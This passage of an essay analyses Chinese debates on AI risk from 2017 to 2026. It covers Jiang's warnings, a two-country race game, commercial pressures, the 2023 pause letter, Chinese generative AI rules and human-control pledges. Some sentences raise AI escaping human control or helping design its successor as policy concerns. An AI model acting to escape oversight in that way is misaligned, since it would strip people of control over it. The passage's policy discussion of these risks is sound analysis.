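Other sources better support his claim that Einstein came to regard the bomb as a forced evil. In 1954 Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter had been a great mistake, though the danger that the Germans would make the bomb gave some justification for it. Einstein's regret came late, since the United States alone had more than two thousand nuclear weapons by 1955. Liang Zheng, a specialist in AI governance at Tsinghua University, described the general problem to Wenhui Bao (2023) as the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and by the time it does, acting is often too late or too expensive. Liang thought that people had escaped the dilemma many times, for example by fitting brakes to cars before selling them widely, but he conceded that AI was moving unusually fast.

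The same article likened the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, to Einstein in old age. Hinton called the danger serious and fairly close, but also said that the idea of stopping AI was too naive. Jiang took nearly the same position in 2017. Others compare AI to the bomb without regret and treat the Manhattan Project as an example to follow. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, found calls for a similar crash effort "thick on the ground", including one from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI.

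### A two-country example

A small example from game theory, which neither Lin nor Jiang used, illustrates where they disagree. Two countries each decide whether to race ahead with AI or hold back, and each cares only about its own result. The numbers measure how good the outcome is for the country making the choice.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
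| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

In its strongest form, Lin's argument is that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other country holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So both race and end up with 1, when they could have had 3 if both had held back. Trust does not help, because a country that was certain of the other's restraint would still do better by racing.

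Suppose that winning the race alone is dangerous for the winner too, so that the 4 drops to 2. A country that expects the other to hold back now prefers to do the same, since 3 is more than 2. Mutual restraint becomes stable, meaning that neither side gains by breaking it. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that expects the other to race still prefers 1 to 0. The outcome depends on trust. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is more than one half.

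The danger affects only one number here, although a runaway AI would also hurt the country that held back. Subtracting 2 from every outcome in which either country races would still leave the threshold at one half, because a country that faces a racing rival suffers the danger whatever it does. The threshold does change if a second racer makes the danger much worse, for instance because both sides then skip safety tests. If the second racer adds more than 1 to the harm, holding back is better even against a rival that races.

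Most of Jiang's warnings are about whether the prize is worth 4 or 2. They include his tiger comparison, in which the tiger eats its owner first, and his claim that people would begin to lose control once AI matched human ability. Lin's own remark that humans and AI each had a 50 per cent chance of wiping out the other would be enough to lower the value to 2, since an even chance of extinction, counted as 0, makes a prize of 4 worth 2 on average. But Lin later said that humanity was unlikely to destroy itself, and somebody who believes that will still value the prize at nearly 4 and keep racing.

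The unemployment Jiang fears, by contrast, would mainly hurt the country that automates, so it lowers the value of racing whether or not the other side races. If the damage came to more than 1 on this scale, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival made no promise to do the same. The jobs argument has faults, but it is the only reason Jiang gave for restraint that does not depend much on what other countries do.

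"If we don't do it, others will" and Jiang's remark about American enthusiasm for military AI are both claims about trust, and both imply that *p* is low. He could therefore believe without contradiction that AI threatens everyone and that China could not stop alone. But he lacked a way to raise *p*. Nothing he said that day would give Beijing or Washington a reason to believe the other, and the years since have not made this easier. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) describes American pressure on Chinese technology firms as growing through three presidencies, and alarm in Washington at Chinese AI models as close to panic. Tsinghua CISS (2025), a security research centre in Beijing, complained that experts from both countries repeatedly agree on the risks at conferences, only for the world to go back to competing.

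That agreement is still useful. Lin told the audience that fearing what science might do does nothing to help a nation survive. In the example, fear in only one country does little good, because the other still sees a prize of 4 and races for it. If both are afraid and each knows that the other is, both see a prize of 2, and promises and inspections have a chance of working. A government acts on the danger it believes in, whatever the real danger is. Jiang had worried since 2015 that people might not recognise the threat until too late, and a government that has not recognised it will keep racing for the 4.

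## Commercial competition, law and international limits from late 2017 to 2026

There is little record of Jiang's own views on AI after the July 2017 debate. An essay attributed to him from that year is titled *人工智能：威胁人类文明的科技之火* ("AI: The Technological Fire Threatening Human Civilisation"), which fits his remark about humanity playing with two dangerous fires. Its text is hard to find, and the title alone does not show what he wanted to limit or who should impose the limits. No interview or lecture has been found in which he responds to ChatGPT, to the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025, or to the events of 2026. He may well have said a good deal, since search engines outside China cover Chinese journals and newspapers thinly. The available evidence does not show whether he changed his mind or ever backed a particular law or treaty.

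Jiang's known position is therefore still that of July 2017. He wanted officials to do less to encourage cost-cutting robots, and he wanted some technologies stopped at the source, but he did not say which technologies or which authority should stop them. People who tried to slow AI after 2022 had to be more specific about what should stop, when, and who would enforce it. There is no sign that Jiang influenced them or the officials who wrote rules for AI in those years.

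### Companies and investors

Jiang distrusted commercial motives, as his remarks on cost-cutting robots and his attack on the impact factor show. Yet the precedents he used in the debate, the Manhattan Project and Two Bombs, One Satellite, were government programmes. A government that no longer wants a bomb can close its own laboratories, but it has less control over AI companies, which raise private money by promising products and may lose customers if they wait.

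Wenhui Bao described this pressure in May 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, knew its models carried risks and promised to be careful, but it was unwilling to pause and hoped society would prepare itself instead. Large firms around the world were rushing to release their own models, and many small firms followed with models for their own fields.

In his 2018 essay, the economist Xu Chenggang defended competition by arguing that every technological revolution in history came out of the market, through private entrepreneurs and the elimination of losers, and that planning cannot produce one. The atomic bomb and the early internet, both of which governments paid for, seem to be exceptions. His claim also concerns who invents things, not whether the inventions are safe. Opponents of AI could even use his argument, because if AI depends on private investment, restricting that investment would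 slow it. Jiang is not known to have proposed this.

Xu also gave a general reason why Jiang's rule about factory robots would be hard to apply. He argued that planners always lack some of the information they need, because people cannot measure or pass on what he called soft data. A factory owner's real motive for buying a robot is one example.

Competition might also make products safer, since customers avoid products that fail. Zhang Weiqiang, who headed the AI governance institute at RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University and tests models for weaknesses, partly agreed. He told Wenhui Bao that full competition helped the industry develop quickly, but that the models' inherent lack of safety needed attention too. A month earlier, RealAI had made SAM, Meta's model for picking out objects in images, fail by adding a few adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to mislead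 a model. RealAI profits from such worries, so Zhang was not neutral. But his firm also supports the view that competition can improve safety, because it shows that people can make a business of finding other companies' faults, though few companies anywhere were doing so in 2023.

Customers can discipline a company only when its mistakes harm them. Someone who loses money to a caller using a relative's cloned voice was probably never a customer of the firm that made the cloning software, so the firm loses no sale. A court can still make the firm pay for the damage. But nobody could sue after the kind of catastrophe Jiang feared, so neither customers nor courts give a company enough reason to guard against it.

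Competition also favours benefits that somebody will pay for. Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Wenhui Bao that AI work on sustainable development was mainly in education and health, where the economic returns were clearer. He thought AI had contributed very little to protecting biodiversity, dealing with climate change or making societies fairer. This fits Jiang's suspicion of the profit motive, though it supports funding neglected uses rather than stopping AI.

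### The six-month pause

Zeng was among more than a thousand people who signed an open letter in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose it. They said other AI research could continue.

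This request is much narrower than stopping a technology at its source, and easier to act on. A laboratory could tell roughly whether it applied to their next model, although the signatories didn't say how to measure "more powerful".

Zeng signed because he believed that large models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks and that the companies building them rarely said how they would prevent harm. He thought society was trying the technology too early and too aggressively. He compared the threat to climate change and thought it might be more urgent.

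Jiang's argument rested on machines outgrowing their makers, but Zeng's concerned current AI, which he said only looked intelligent. In his view a model had no concept of "I", so it could not tell itself from others, put itself in their place or understand their feelings. He worried that people were letting such tools replace human decision-makers although the tools could not bear responsibility, and that fabricated text and images were destroying trust. The usual reassurance that AI is still far from human intelligence, which Wei Hui had offered Jiang in 2017, does not answer Zeng's concerns, because a system that understands nothing can still do great damage if put in charge of something important.

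That makes Zeng's case easier to accept than Jiang's, but it supports a pause less directly. Halting the training of larger models would do little about fake images or misplaced responsibility, because the models already on sale could cause both. Zeng also wanted rules on use, which would help more. He said cities should leave room for people to live without AI and let them choose whether to use it. Jiang's fear that a more capable system might escape control supports a halt to training more directly, because the obvious precaution is not to build such a system.

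Shen Qiusha, a reporter for Wenhui Bao, thought the letter was closer to Zeng's concerns, because the signatories seemed to worry less about AI overtaking human intelligence than about it dissolving the meaning of human life and the relations between people. But the signatories also asked, as Jiang does, whether anyone should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually surpass and replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

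Zeng called six months a trial period, much better than no preparation but too short to think through the risks and guard against them. A fixed pause ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Jiang's demand that people think through the dangers before raising the tiger has the opposite fault, because opponents can always name another danger and the thinking need never end. It would be better to require developers to produce specified evidence before they resume, but neither man proposed such a rule.

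No government imposed the pause, and the leading laboratories kept working on stronger models. Elon Musk signed the letter in the month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, Yann LeCun opposed it, and Geoffrey Hinton, still at Google, kept quiet. After resigning, Hinton said that people at least knew what to do about climate change, such as cutting carbon emissions, but had no idea where to start with AI. Limiting the training of large models is probably the nearest equivalent to cutting emissions, and it is hard to achieve for a similar reason, since whoever cuts alone bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone else.

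### Chinese rules on products

On 11 April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft measures for companies that offer the public generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua told Wenhui Bao that the draft put a "bridle" on the technology. It required developers to use reliable sources of data and tell people that AI had produced the content, and it held whoever was responsible for any damage accountable. He was fairly optimistic because the draft came less than five months after ChatGPT's release. He wanted regulators to set strict limits in high-risk fields and require little more than a label for ordinary office work and entertainment.

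The final measures took effect that August. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a far more capable model outside these rules if it did not release it. Jiang, by contrast, thought the time to intervene was before a dangerous technology existed. The exemption is sensible if the main risks are false information and leaks of personal data, which arise when people use a product. But it leaves a serious gap if a model could be dangerous inside the laboratory, for instance because somebody steals it or because it helps to design its successor.

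The measures commit the state to giving development and security equal weight. Wenhui Bao had used a similar formula in its headline for the 2017 debate, calling for sprinting ahead with original research while applying the ethical "brakes". Jiang would presumably object that the formula leaves open what happens when the two goals conflict.

By 2026 China was moving towards drafting a broader AI law. *中国人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI Legislation in China"), an article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, opposes the common demand to regulate AI early, strictly and across the board. It argues that this demand treats AI as uniform and all its risks as if they arrived together, when they differ by stage of development, ability and setting. Jiang's 2017 argument is open to this criticism because it ran from factory robots through unemployment to human extinction, which each need a different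 law, if any.

The article's diagnosis conflicts less with Jiang's position. It traces many of the risks to a mismatch between 能, roughly capability, and 智, roughly intelligence or judgement, and proposes that the law should fit both to the task. But if capability exceeds judgement, one way to restore the fit is to hold capability back until judgement catches up, which is close to what Jiang wanted, at least for the most dangerous systems. The argument against acting early also depends on lawmakers noticing when a new stage begins, and Jiang doubted that they would.

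### Promises of human control

Internationally, Chinese officials have preferred principles to bans. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called on developers to always keep AI under human control and on major powers to be prudent about its military use. It also affirmed every country's equal right to develop AI. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden reached a narrow agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

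A government can honour both commitments and still build AI as fast as it likes. The nuclear commitment covers how armed forces use a system, while Jiang wanted to stop some systems before anyone made them. Its effect also depends on what counts as control, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation takes part in the decision without controlling it. The 2023 initiative's call to keep all AI under human control is much more demanding, and a government that took it literally might have to stop training systems it did not know how to control. But the initiative includes no test for whether people have control and no provision for what should happen if they lose it.
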